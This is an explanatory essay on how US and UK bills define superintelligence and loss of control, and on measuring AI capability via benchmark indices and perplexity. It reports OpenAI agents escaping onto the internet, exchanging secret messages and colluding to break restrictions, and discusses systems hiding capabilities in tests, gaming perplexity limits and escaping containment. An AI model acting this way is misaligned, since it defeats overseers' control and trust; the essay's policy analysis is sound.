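The adviser does not work autonomously, but it may still meet the definition in S. 2938, which includes systems that could "easily be modified" to do so. Developers have turned chatbots into agents by adding software that lets them use tools and continue working without a new request. If a few days' work would do the same for the adviser, it would meet this part of the definition. A machine that outperforms every programmer could probably also work out how to modify itself once it had the tools.

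Under ControlAI's bill, the adviser's classification depends on whether it can itself cause serious damage if it only tells people what to do. For example, a criminal gang might ask it how to disable the police radio network and follow its instructions exactly. The bill's definition of an ASI system doesn't address this case. Elsewhere in the bill, however, an AI system has a skill "independently" even if people provide "execution at the direction of the system". A court that applied the same idea to the main definition would probably count the adviser as an ASI system, because its advice on how to defeat the authorities would be better than any general's.

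The British definition's strangest result is that it covers the adaptive program, which almost nobody would call intelligent, let alone superintelligent. The program qualifies because it adapts and the authorities can't stop it. A defender of the bill could reply that a statute can give a word a special meaning, and that the country needs protection from this program whatever we call it. That is a fair point about the law, but MPs who vote to ban "superintelligence" might not realize that the ban covers a computer virus, and existing laws against hacking could already cover anyone who released it.

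Sanders and Casar's disempowerment test excludes the program because it can't plan, and S. 2938 excludes it because it lacks broad cognitive ability. Both texts therefore stay closer to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", but an unintelligent machine could do enormous damage without counting as a superintelligence under either definition.

The obedient agent is classified differently under the American texts and the British bill. Its obedience makes no difference under Sanders and Casar's ability test, because matching people is enough. Obedience may not exclude it under S. 2938 either, since that definition concerns what the agent can do to itself, and an agent that can write software might be able to rewrite its own. Under the British bill, a single agent of this kind would not be an ASI system, because one machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult couldn't defeat the army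 or the police.

### What "beyond human control" leaves open

Whether a system is beyond human control depends on which humans are meant, though people often talk as if humans were a single group. The police may be unable to control the adaptive program while the person who wrote it can still turn it off with a password. Everyone outside Lord Strasburger's small group is in danger because the group controls its machine perfectly.

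The texts differ on this. ControlAI's list of relevant authorities doesn't include the developer or the operator, so a machine that fully obeyed its owner could be an ASI system if the owner could use it to overthrow the government. The bill also applies to the Crown, so the armed forces would commit an offence if they deliberately operated such a machine. S. 2938 has a separate definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which depends mainly on the wishes of "human designers or operators". Under that definition, operators who ordered a coup would not have lost control of a machine that carried it out, but they would have lost control of one that refused, because it would be acting contrary to its instructions.

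That definition has seven parts, and any one is enough. An AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
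- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

On a literal reading, a chatbot that answers in English when its user asked for French has behaved contrary to its instructions. The word "otherwise" in the last item might persuade a court that the other items also require harm, but the text attaches harm only to the last one. A list this broad makes some sense for a testing programme, because researchers want to find minor failures before major ones. It would be useless as a threshold for superintelligence, and the drafters don't use it that way. Their definition of superintelligence refers to "human control or oversight" and does not mention the loss-of-control scenario.

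In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", which Lord Hunt quoted in the Hansard debate. An agent that ignored a stop command for ten seconds before an engineer unplugged it would meet the American definition but fall far short of the institute's worst case. Lord Strasburger imagined something in between, with a machine seizing computer networks and power grids and making it extremely hard for people ever to regain control.

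The duration of a loss of control matters because short ones have already happened. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. This was a loss of control under S. 2938, because the agents went beyond their intended scope. It was reversible if the company could shut them down once it knew. If losing control were enough to define superintelligence, with no minimum duration, the agents would have become superintelligent in July and perhaps stopped being superintelligent when they were discovered.

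A definition also has to specify the defences the system faces. The adaptive program may be unstoppable because it exploits a flaw in the software that runs power stations. If engineers fix the flaw, the authorities can stop the program, and it is no longer an ASI system even though its code has not changed. Conversely, if the government cuts its spending on cyber security, a company that was lawfully operating a powerful system might find that it is now operating a superintelligence. Under the British bill, the company would then commit a new offence each day it continued.

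The drafters could tie the standard to the defences of a particular year. A fixed date works well enough in a cognitive definition such as the one by Genewein and colleagues, but a law against uncontrollable machines is supposed to protect people from present dangers. If the standard were permanently tied to the defences of 2026, the law would still ban systems that the police of 2036 could easily stop, and it would permit a system that had become unstoppable because defences had since got worse.

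"Can" is vague about probability as well. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating the authorities each time it tries. Most people would say that it can't defeat them, but if it could make a thousand independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. None of the bills gives a probability or a number of attempts.

All three bills define superintelligence by capability. S. 2938 refers to a "capacity", Sanders and Casar's disempowerment test to "sufficient capabilities", and the British bill to what a system "can" do. None requires a machine to have escaped human control. This is sensible in a law meant to prevent disasters, but it makes "beyond human control" a poor description of what the bills cover. Most governments could not defeat their own armies, yet they usually control them because soldiers obey orders. A machine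 could likewise have the power to overthrow a government and never use it.

Whether it would use that power depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes another American proposal, which is concerned with these propensities. The bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with objectives of its own, rather than the use of AI as a tool in human hands. The British definition doesn't require a system to have its own objectives, so an ASI system could be either a tool or a creature.

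### Whether anyone could test for it

A power-based definition doesn't contradict itself, and it gives a definite answer in some cases. A pocket calculator is not a superintelligence under any of these bills, while a machine that had overthrown the government and was still in charge would be one under the British bill. The cases in between are hard to check, and in those cases a regulator needs an answer before the machine acts.

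The only way to find out for certain whether a system can defeat the armed forces is to let it try, so a full test of the British definition would be safe only if the system lost. If it won, the regulator would have proved that the system was illegal but might no longer be able to stop it. By contrast, nobody would be hurt if a machine won the contest against experts that Genewein and colleagues describe.

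Testers could use substitutes, such as putting a system in a copy of a power company's network or having it play a war game against serving officers. S. 2938 would have skilled teams attack models as a sophisticated enemy might, with independent assessors where feasible. Success in a realistic simulation would be good evidence of danger, but failure would be weaker evidence of safety, because real attackers may find weaknesses that the simulation left out and because a system might hold back. The bill lists "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as a form of scheming. A system could also hold back on a cognitive test, but being fooled is much worse when the hidden ability is the ability to defeat the people running the test.

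Enforcement runs into a similar difficulty. Sanders and Casar would create a federal agency to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Under their ability test, this could be as simple as deleting a file. But if the machine qualified because it could disempower humanity, the agency might be unable to destroy it without its cooperation. ControlAI's bill would have a British court order the destruction of forfeited model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That should work well if the company that built the machine still had it contained in a data centre, but not if the machine had already escaped. Both bills would therefore have to be enforced mostly before a machine could resist or escape.

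### "Superintelligence cannot be controlled"

When Sobel introduced his bill, he told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI "under human control". Pinsent Masons also quotes him as saying that it could improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. His bill defines superintelligent AI as a system that can get past the country's authorities, so it follows from the definition that the authorities would have trouble controlling it. If he instead meant an AI much more intelligent than people, then his claim about control is an important one about the world and needs evidence.

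The danger is that someone will switch between the two meanings within one argument. They might begin with evidence that companies will soon build machines more intelligent than any person, and call these machines superintelligences. They might then add that superintelligences can't be controlled, which sounds certain because the law defines them that way, and conclude that the new machines can't be controlled. This doesn't follow, because "superintelligence" has a different meaning in each step. The conclusion could still be true, and there are serious arguments that greater intelligence leads to loss of control, but a definition can't replace those arguments.

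The objection is strongest against a definition that requires actual escape. The British wording requires only the capability, so whether such a machine would ever turn against the authorities is still a factual question. Under S. 2938, people can at least ask whether a machine with the first two features, autonomy and broad human-level ability, could also modify itself and get round its controls. Sanders and Casar's definition leaves even more open, since a machine that passes the ability test is a superintelligence whether or not anyone can control it. Sanders told Cappelletti that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control" once it became smarter than people. Under the ability test in his bill, this is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

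Circularity is also less of a problem for a law than for an argument. Murder is unlawful killing, so "murder is unlawful" is true by definition, but the law against murder still has a purpose because courts have to decide which killings were murders. Similarly, under a law against uncontrollable machines, someone would still have to decide which machines are uncontrollable.

But that is what people disagree about. Hardly anyone favours building a machine that could overthrow the government on its own initiative. A company that wants to build a more intelligent machine will say that it knows how to control the machine and therefore isn't building a superintelligence. Defining superintelligence by loss of control can make a ban sound less controversial than it is, because most of the disagreement is then about which projects the ban covers. ControlAI seems to have expected this argument. Under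 its bill, a person who deliberately tries to develop an ASI system cannot use benefits of any kind, or voluntary safety commitments, as a defence.

### Measurable precursors

Defenders of the British bill have a good answer to many of these problems: prosecutors would seldom have to prove that a machine could defeat the army. ControlAI's bill applies largely to what it calls precursors, meaning inputs, skills and research that bring such a machine closer. The Home Secretary would specify the details in regulations, which must include the following.

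| Type of precursor | What the regulations must include | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must keep records of who gets it and report to the government |
| Skill | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers must take precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Intentionally engaging in it is an offence |

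Suppose a company trains a new model, and its success rate on a set of difficult hacking tasks rises from 20% to 60%. An expert who considers this increase meaningful can call it a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. The law would then presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of developing an ASI system or helping someone to develop one. To convict the company of recklessness, the prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have, but nobody would need to test the model against the police at any stage.

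The government could also act before anyone broke the law. If a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order. Regulating precursor skills largely solves the testing problem, because researchers can measure hacking ability on an isolated network and repeat the test on the next model.

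The American proposals also use measurable substitutes. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the testing programme in S. 2938 covers models trained with more than 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the pause but not to the testing programme. Training computation is much easier to measure than power over governments, but it is a crude guide to that power because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

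According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Systems that nobody would call superintelligent already have some of these characteristics. For example, a program that plays poker well has to bluff, so it can deceive people. Whether the ban would cover it would depend on how the new department interpreted "deceive".

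ControlAI's list has similar problems with borderline cases. A program that trades shares on its own, and earns enough to rent more computers, has some ability to acquire financial resources. Security companies want AI that can break into a network to find weaknesses before criminals do. The bill requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk, which would help, but regulators would still have to decide how much hacking skill is too much. The ban on accelerants has no such requirement of proportionality. It would cover a laboratory that deliberately worked towards AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research and choose the methods themselves, without a person's approval at each important stage. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, the same as for developing an ASI system.

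Precursors make the law workable because they rely on tests of particular abilities and records of computing power, rather than on a judgment about who would win a conflict. The definition of superintelligence therefore matters less in court than its place at the front of the bill suggests, but it still matters when the government wants to extend the list. The Home Secretary can add a fifth skill only if people could reasonably regard progress in it as a sign that an ASI system is getting closer. To judge that, the government would need some theory of how a machine's abilities would give it power over the authorities.

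## Do different abilities add up to one quantity?

Such a theory would be much simpler if a machine's abilities all improved together. The government could then track a single number, and "more intelligent" would mean a higher number. If abilities are separate, a machine could get much better at hacking without understanding politics any better, and there might be no single answer to whether it had become more intelligent. The best-known evidence that abilities are correlated comes from tests on people.

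### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and completing visual patterns. Psychologists call this pattern of results the positive manifold. Fourati describes it as pervasive in studies based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts a general factor, *g*, at the top of its hierarchy of abilities.

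A simple way to look for a general factor, *g*, is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Suppose people take ten tests and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. The best weighted sum then accounts for 55% of the variation in the scores, compared with only 10% if the tests were unrelated. The other 45% is left over, so someone with a high *g* can still have a poor memory.

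The correlations don't prove that the tests have a common cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the same 55% factor, although none of the 100 abilities is general. Abilities might also help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. Fourati thinks the correlations imply this kind of mutual reinforcement, but in Thomson's example they arise without it.

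A general factor such as *g* can be useful even if nobody knows its cause, just as economists use a price index without assuming that all prices change for the same reason. But *g* summarises differences among people, and, like other findings from human tests, it may not apply to machines.

### The general factor in AI models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a similar factor in AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for these models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

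The largest component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive, at 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.23 for a test of repairing software and 0.19 for the hardest level of a mathematics test. A model that did well at one of these therefore tended to do well at the others. The estimated scores may have somewhat inflated the component's share, because the method assumes that models with similar results on some tests will have similar results on the rest.

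In a later comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference is better evidence of generality than the overall figure, because two mathematics tests would rank models similarly even if mathematical ability were unrelated to other skills.

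A serious objection to both results is that the general component may mostly measure how much a model has benefited from advances in computing power and training, which newer models usually have more of. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, but the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar effect in models, since those released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models of the same age and size would be a fairer test.

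The component is still meaningful despite this objection. If more computing power improves everything at once, developers can use it to raise abilities together. But the cause would be something developers do to models, which need not correspond to a single ability inside each model.

Epoch AI also found a second component, only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five that scored lowest.

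"Claudiness" is evidence about why a general component exists. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are somewhat stronger evidence.

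In the deep world, a model with a very high score should also do well at a kind of work that nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, its score reflects a list of skills that developers chose to train, so it gives much less reason to expect success outside that list. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the general component predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual.

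### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations led Epoch AI to create a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI uses it to compare models even when the older ones took tests that newer ones find too easy. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the rating system in chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, C, minus the benchmark's difficulty, D:

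expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a controls how steeply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model with ability 10 points higher should score 73%, and one 20 points higher should score 88%. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the scores it has. Some benchmarks need an adjustment, because random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

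*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4 according to Epoch AI. That range is wider than the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so small leads on the index may mean little, but the rise of 20 points in a year is much harder to dismiss.

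Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 174 does not mean 16% more ability than GPT-5. Scores also depend on which tests are included. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The two versions share few tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

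Even the distances between models' scores on the index depend on Epoch AI's assumption that benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve in the formula. Stretching the top of the scale and redrawing each benchmark's curve to match would change the gaps between models, but not their order or the predicted test results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Genewein and colleagues consider the method a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. It may predict scores on similar tests well, but it can't establish that one model is twice as far above people as another.

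The index doesn't have a human level either, because Epoch AI calculates it from models' scores. Researchers could give the same tests to people, but people might not fit on the scale. Suppose models' scores give one benchmark a difficulty of 170 and another a difficulty of 140, and a is 0.1 for both. If a person scores 95% on the harder benchmark and 5% on the easier one, the first score implies an ability of about 199 and the second an ability of about 111. No single number fits both scores, because what is hard for models need not be hard for people. ARC-AGI-3 was an extreme case when it came out, easy for people and very hard for the leading models.

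### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't need a collection of benchmarks. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well they do it. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is based on the geometric mean of these probabilities, so probabilities of one half and one eighth also give 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 only if the text were perfectly predictable.

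*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI publishes. Given "I really like", a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in the text, and average the results. A probability of one quarter gives about 1.39, and lower values are better.

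Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of data. The two are equivalent because a good predictor can give likely words short codes, which shortens the whole text. Legg and Hutter's score also relies on compression, through Kolmogorov complexity, but a company can calculate log-perplexity.

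overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures OpenAI gave. The last two columns follow from them.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
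| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The change from 40% to 47% sounds small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that made important discoveries in mathematics. The scale ranks models, but it doesn't predict what a model with a given score will be able to do.

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own files, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's measurement method might have produced the sudden change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this unlikely but possible,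 and notes that OpenAI admitted the test set was small.

A bigger weakness of perplexity is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

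In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies keep building more intelligent AI but use the measure to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". According to Constantin (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

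A limit relative to people also requires placing people on the scale, and perplexity isn't a useful way to do that. A programmer who had to assign a probability to every token in OpenAI's files might do worse than GPT-3.5 and still write much better software. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by suggesting that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies could apply that rule without knowing a person's perplexity, but the limit would then no longer measure how much more intelligent a model was than people.

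Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone to set a limit because it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. He also argued that loss is easy to game. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods and apply them once the limit was lifted.

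*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could cheat a limit based on perplexity. A model that gives the letter "Z" a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a "Z", because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

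Honest companies could have trouble comparing their figures too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 90 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Researchers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies.

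Larsen and colleagues still support a limit based on perplexity, because it would slow progress and companies could improve the rules later. Those are reasonable grounds for a policy, but they don't make perplexity a measure of intelligence. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that developers could create a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone. That system could have the same perplexity as a model that doesn't exceed people at AI research.

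### Comparing abilities without one quantity

A machine can exceed a person even if no single quantity measures both. Suppose researchers score a person and two machines out of 100 on three abilities.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Machine A | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 40 |

Machine A is better than the person at everything on the list, so it ranks higher whatever weights we choose, like the centre fielder in the baseball example. Someone could object that the list leaves out an ability, but people can settle which abilities count without finding a common unit for mathematics and business.

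Machine B's rank, however, depends on how the abilities are weighted. If all three have equal weight, it averages 75 and the person averages 65. If running a business counts for more than half the total and the other two abilities split the rest equally, the person comes out ahead. The marks don't determine which weighting is right, so the claim that Machine B "exceeds" the person has no definite meaning until a weighting is chosen. AGI scores have the same problem, because the choice of averaging rule can also reverse the order of two uneven systems.

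People can agree about Machine B without agreeing on exact weights. If one employer thinks business should count for 20% and another thinks 40%, both must conclude that the machine is better overall. The question has no agreed answer only when reasonable weights fall on both sides of one half.

A general factor makes clear cases like Machine A more common. If two systems had ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one would be better at all ten would be 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the chance would rise to 2 in 11. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, one system would be better at all ten unless the two tied. The correlations researchers have found are high enough for "more intelligent" to be a useful phrase in many comparisons, but too low for it to be meaningful in all of them.

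The factor also can't provide the missing weights, because principal component analysis weights a test by how strongly its scores vary with those on the other tests, not by how much anyone values the ability it measures. If every model in a study scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analysis would give that ability no weight, even though an employer might refuse to hire anyone who lacked it.

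## Which people, which tasks and by how much?

Even if everyone agreed on how to weight the tasks, they could still disagree about what it means to exceed *all* human intelligence. It could mean exceeding each person separately or exceeding everyone working together. Exceeding each person separately could mean having a higher average score than any person or outscoring every person at every task.

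### Three people and a machine

Suppose a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a machine all take tests in medicine, engineering and law.

| | Medicine | Engineering | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Machine | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

By the *average standard*, the machine exceeds all three people, because 7 is higher than 5. By the *champion standard*, which requires it to beat the best person at every task, it fails in all three subjects. It also fails the *team standard*, because the three people score 9 in everything if they give each subject to whoever is best at it.

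Different weights could change only the first result, and the team would still beat the machine. Ana would overtake the machine if medicine counted for more than two-thirds of the total. Only one subject can count for that much, so the machine always beats at least two of the three people.

The result also depends on how the tasks are combined. If the job is to open a clinic that will be only as good as its weakest part, any one of the three people alone would score 3, the machine 7 and the team 9. But each of the three people would beat the machine if a prize went to the best single piece of work in any subject.

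Beating every person's average score gets easier as the list of subjects gets longer, because people specialise and most of us are bad at most jobs. If there were 100 subjects and 100 people, each scoring 9 in a different subject and 3 in the other 99, everyone's average would be 3.06. A machine that scored 4 in every subject would have a higher average than anyone, so it would be "smarter than any human" in one sense. But that description would be very misleading, because an employer would prefer a specialist for every job.

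The team standard is usually the hardest to meet. A machine that scored 10 in every subject would meet the champion standard but could still lose to the team if Ben's advice on equipment raised Ana's work in medicine from 9 to 11. But if the three people argued all day and their joint work fell to 6, even the original machine would beat them. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying large, well-coordinated groups of experts in their definition of ASI. A fair contest also needs a time limit and a fixed number of copies of the machine, since three people can do three jobs at once.

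Bostrom's 1998 definition and the top level of the scheme by Morris and colleagues both use the champion standard. Public forecasts are often less clear. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years. The first part could refer to the average standard or the champion standard. The second part sounds like the team standard, but a warehouse full of pocket calculators could do more sums per second than everyone alive without matching what people can achieve together.

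### Tasks where nobody can do better

Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which no machine can win against a careful player, but it doesn't specify the others. Some writers on AI alignment use a more exact rule, which requires a superintelligence to be either far better than every person at a cognitive task or *optimal* at it, meaning nothing could do better. A machine that never loses at noughts and crosses meets the second condition.

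The rule works well when someone has calculated the best possible result. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a computer to check every game, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in English draughts leads to a draw. Nobody has done this for chess, but a chess program can still pass by easily beating every human player.

The rule is harder to apply when a machine only equals the best people and nobody knows the best possible result. Suppose two expert planners and a machine all find a delivery route of 412 km. The machine is optimal if no shorter route exists, but if one does, the machine has only matched the planners and fails. For a large enough problem, it may be impossible in practice to find out whether a shorter route exists.

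The limit also depends on how we define the task. Two players who never lose at noughts and crosses are equally good against a perfect opponent, but one may set better traps and beat careless opponents more often. If the task includes everything that happens in the room, a player could win by distracting the opponent, and a machine might be very good at that. Whoever defines the task has to decide whether this counts as skill or cheating.

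Other tasks have a limit that people have almost reached. If the best radiologist reads 99% of a set of X-rays correctly, a machine that makes no errors is only one percentage point better. On some tasks, chance sets the limit. No intelligence can consistently predict a fair roulette wheel, so a machine that does no better than a gambler is optimal.

Machines are ineligible for some tasks simply because they aren't human. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. This exclusion is sensible because a machine can be better or worse than people at weighing evidence even though only a person can be a juror.

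Therapy is harder to divide in this way. Some patients may be comforted partly by knowing that another person is listening. Suppose they prefer a machine's replies when they don't know who wrote them, but a therapist's when they do. The machine is then better at writing replies but worse at comforting patients, so a definition has to specify which task counts.

### How much better is "greatly"?

Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a superintelligence to "greatly" exceed people. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes an AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such an AI until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement therefore doesn't define superintelligence as uncontrollable,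 because that would make the first condition impossible to meet.

"Significantly" probably means "by a lot" here, but statisticians use it for a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If a machine won 5,100 of 10,000 games against the best human player, with no draws, its lead would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligent, even at that game.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, requires an ASI's lead over the best people to be twice as large as the best people's lead over the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This margin is based on differences we already know something about, since many people have seen how much better an outstanding surgeon or programmer is than an ordinary one.

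The number is less exact than it looks because the size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a typical professional takes ten hours to write a report and the best takes five.

| Scale | Typical professional | Best person | An ASI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 10 | 5 | −5 hours, which is impossible |
| Reports per 100 hours | 10 | 20 | 40, or 2.5 hours per report |
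| Speed as a multiple | 1 | 2 | 8, or 1.25 hours per report |

The last row treats equal multiples as equal gaps. The best person is twice as fast as the typical professional, so an ASI would have to be four times as fast as the best person. None of these scales is wrong, but ASI is impossible on one of them, and the speeds required by the other two differ by a factor of two.

Chess has a more natural scale, because differences in rating correspond to expected results. If the best player is rated 300 points above a typical professional, they should score about 85% against that professional. A machine rated 600 points above the best player, twice that gap, should score about 97% against them. Most cognitive tasks aren't contests between two players, though, so researchers would first have to find a scale for each task on which "twice the gap" meant something similar.

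We can also compare a machine with people without using units, by checking whether anyone can improve on its output. Its weather forecasts can be imperfect and still exceed ours, as long as nobody can correct their errors, for example by noticing that the July forecasts are always two degrees too warm. The same test works for plans. If a person can reliably find a better way to reach the machine's goal, the machine isn't ahead at planning. But this test sets no margin, so a machine only slightly better than the best forecaster would pass. Failing to find a mistake is also weaker evidence than finding one, because it's possible that nobody looked carefully.

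### Forecasts that depend on the wording

Different wordings can produce very different forecasts even when they seem to describe the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each researcher was randomly assigned to estimate either when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, or when it would be possible to build machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

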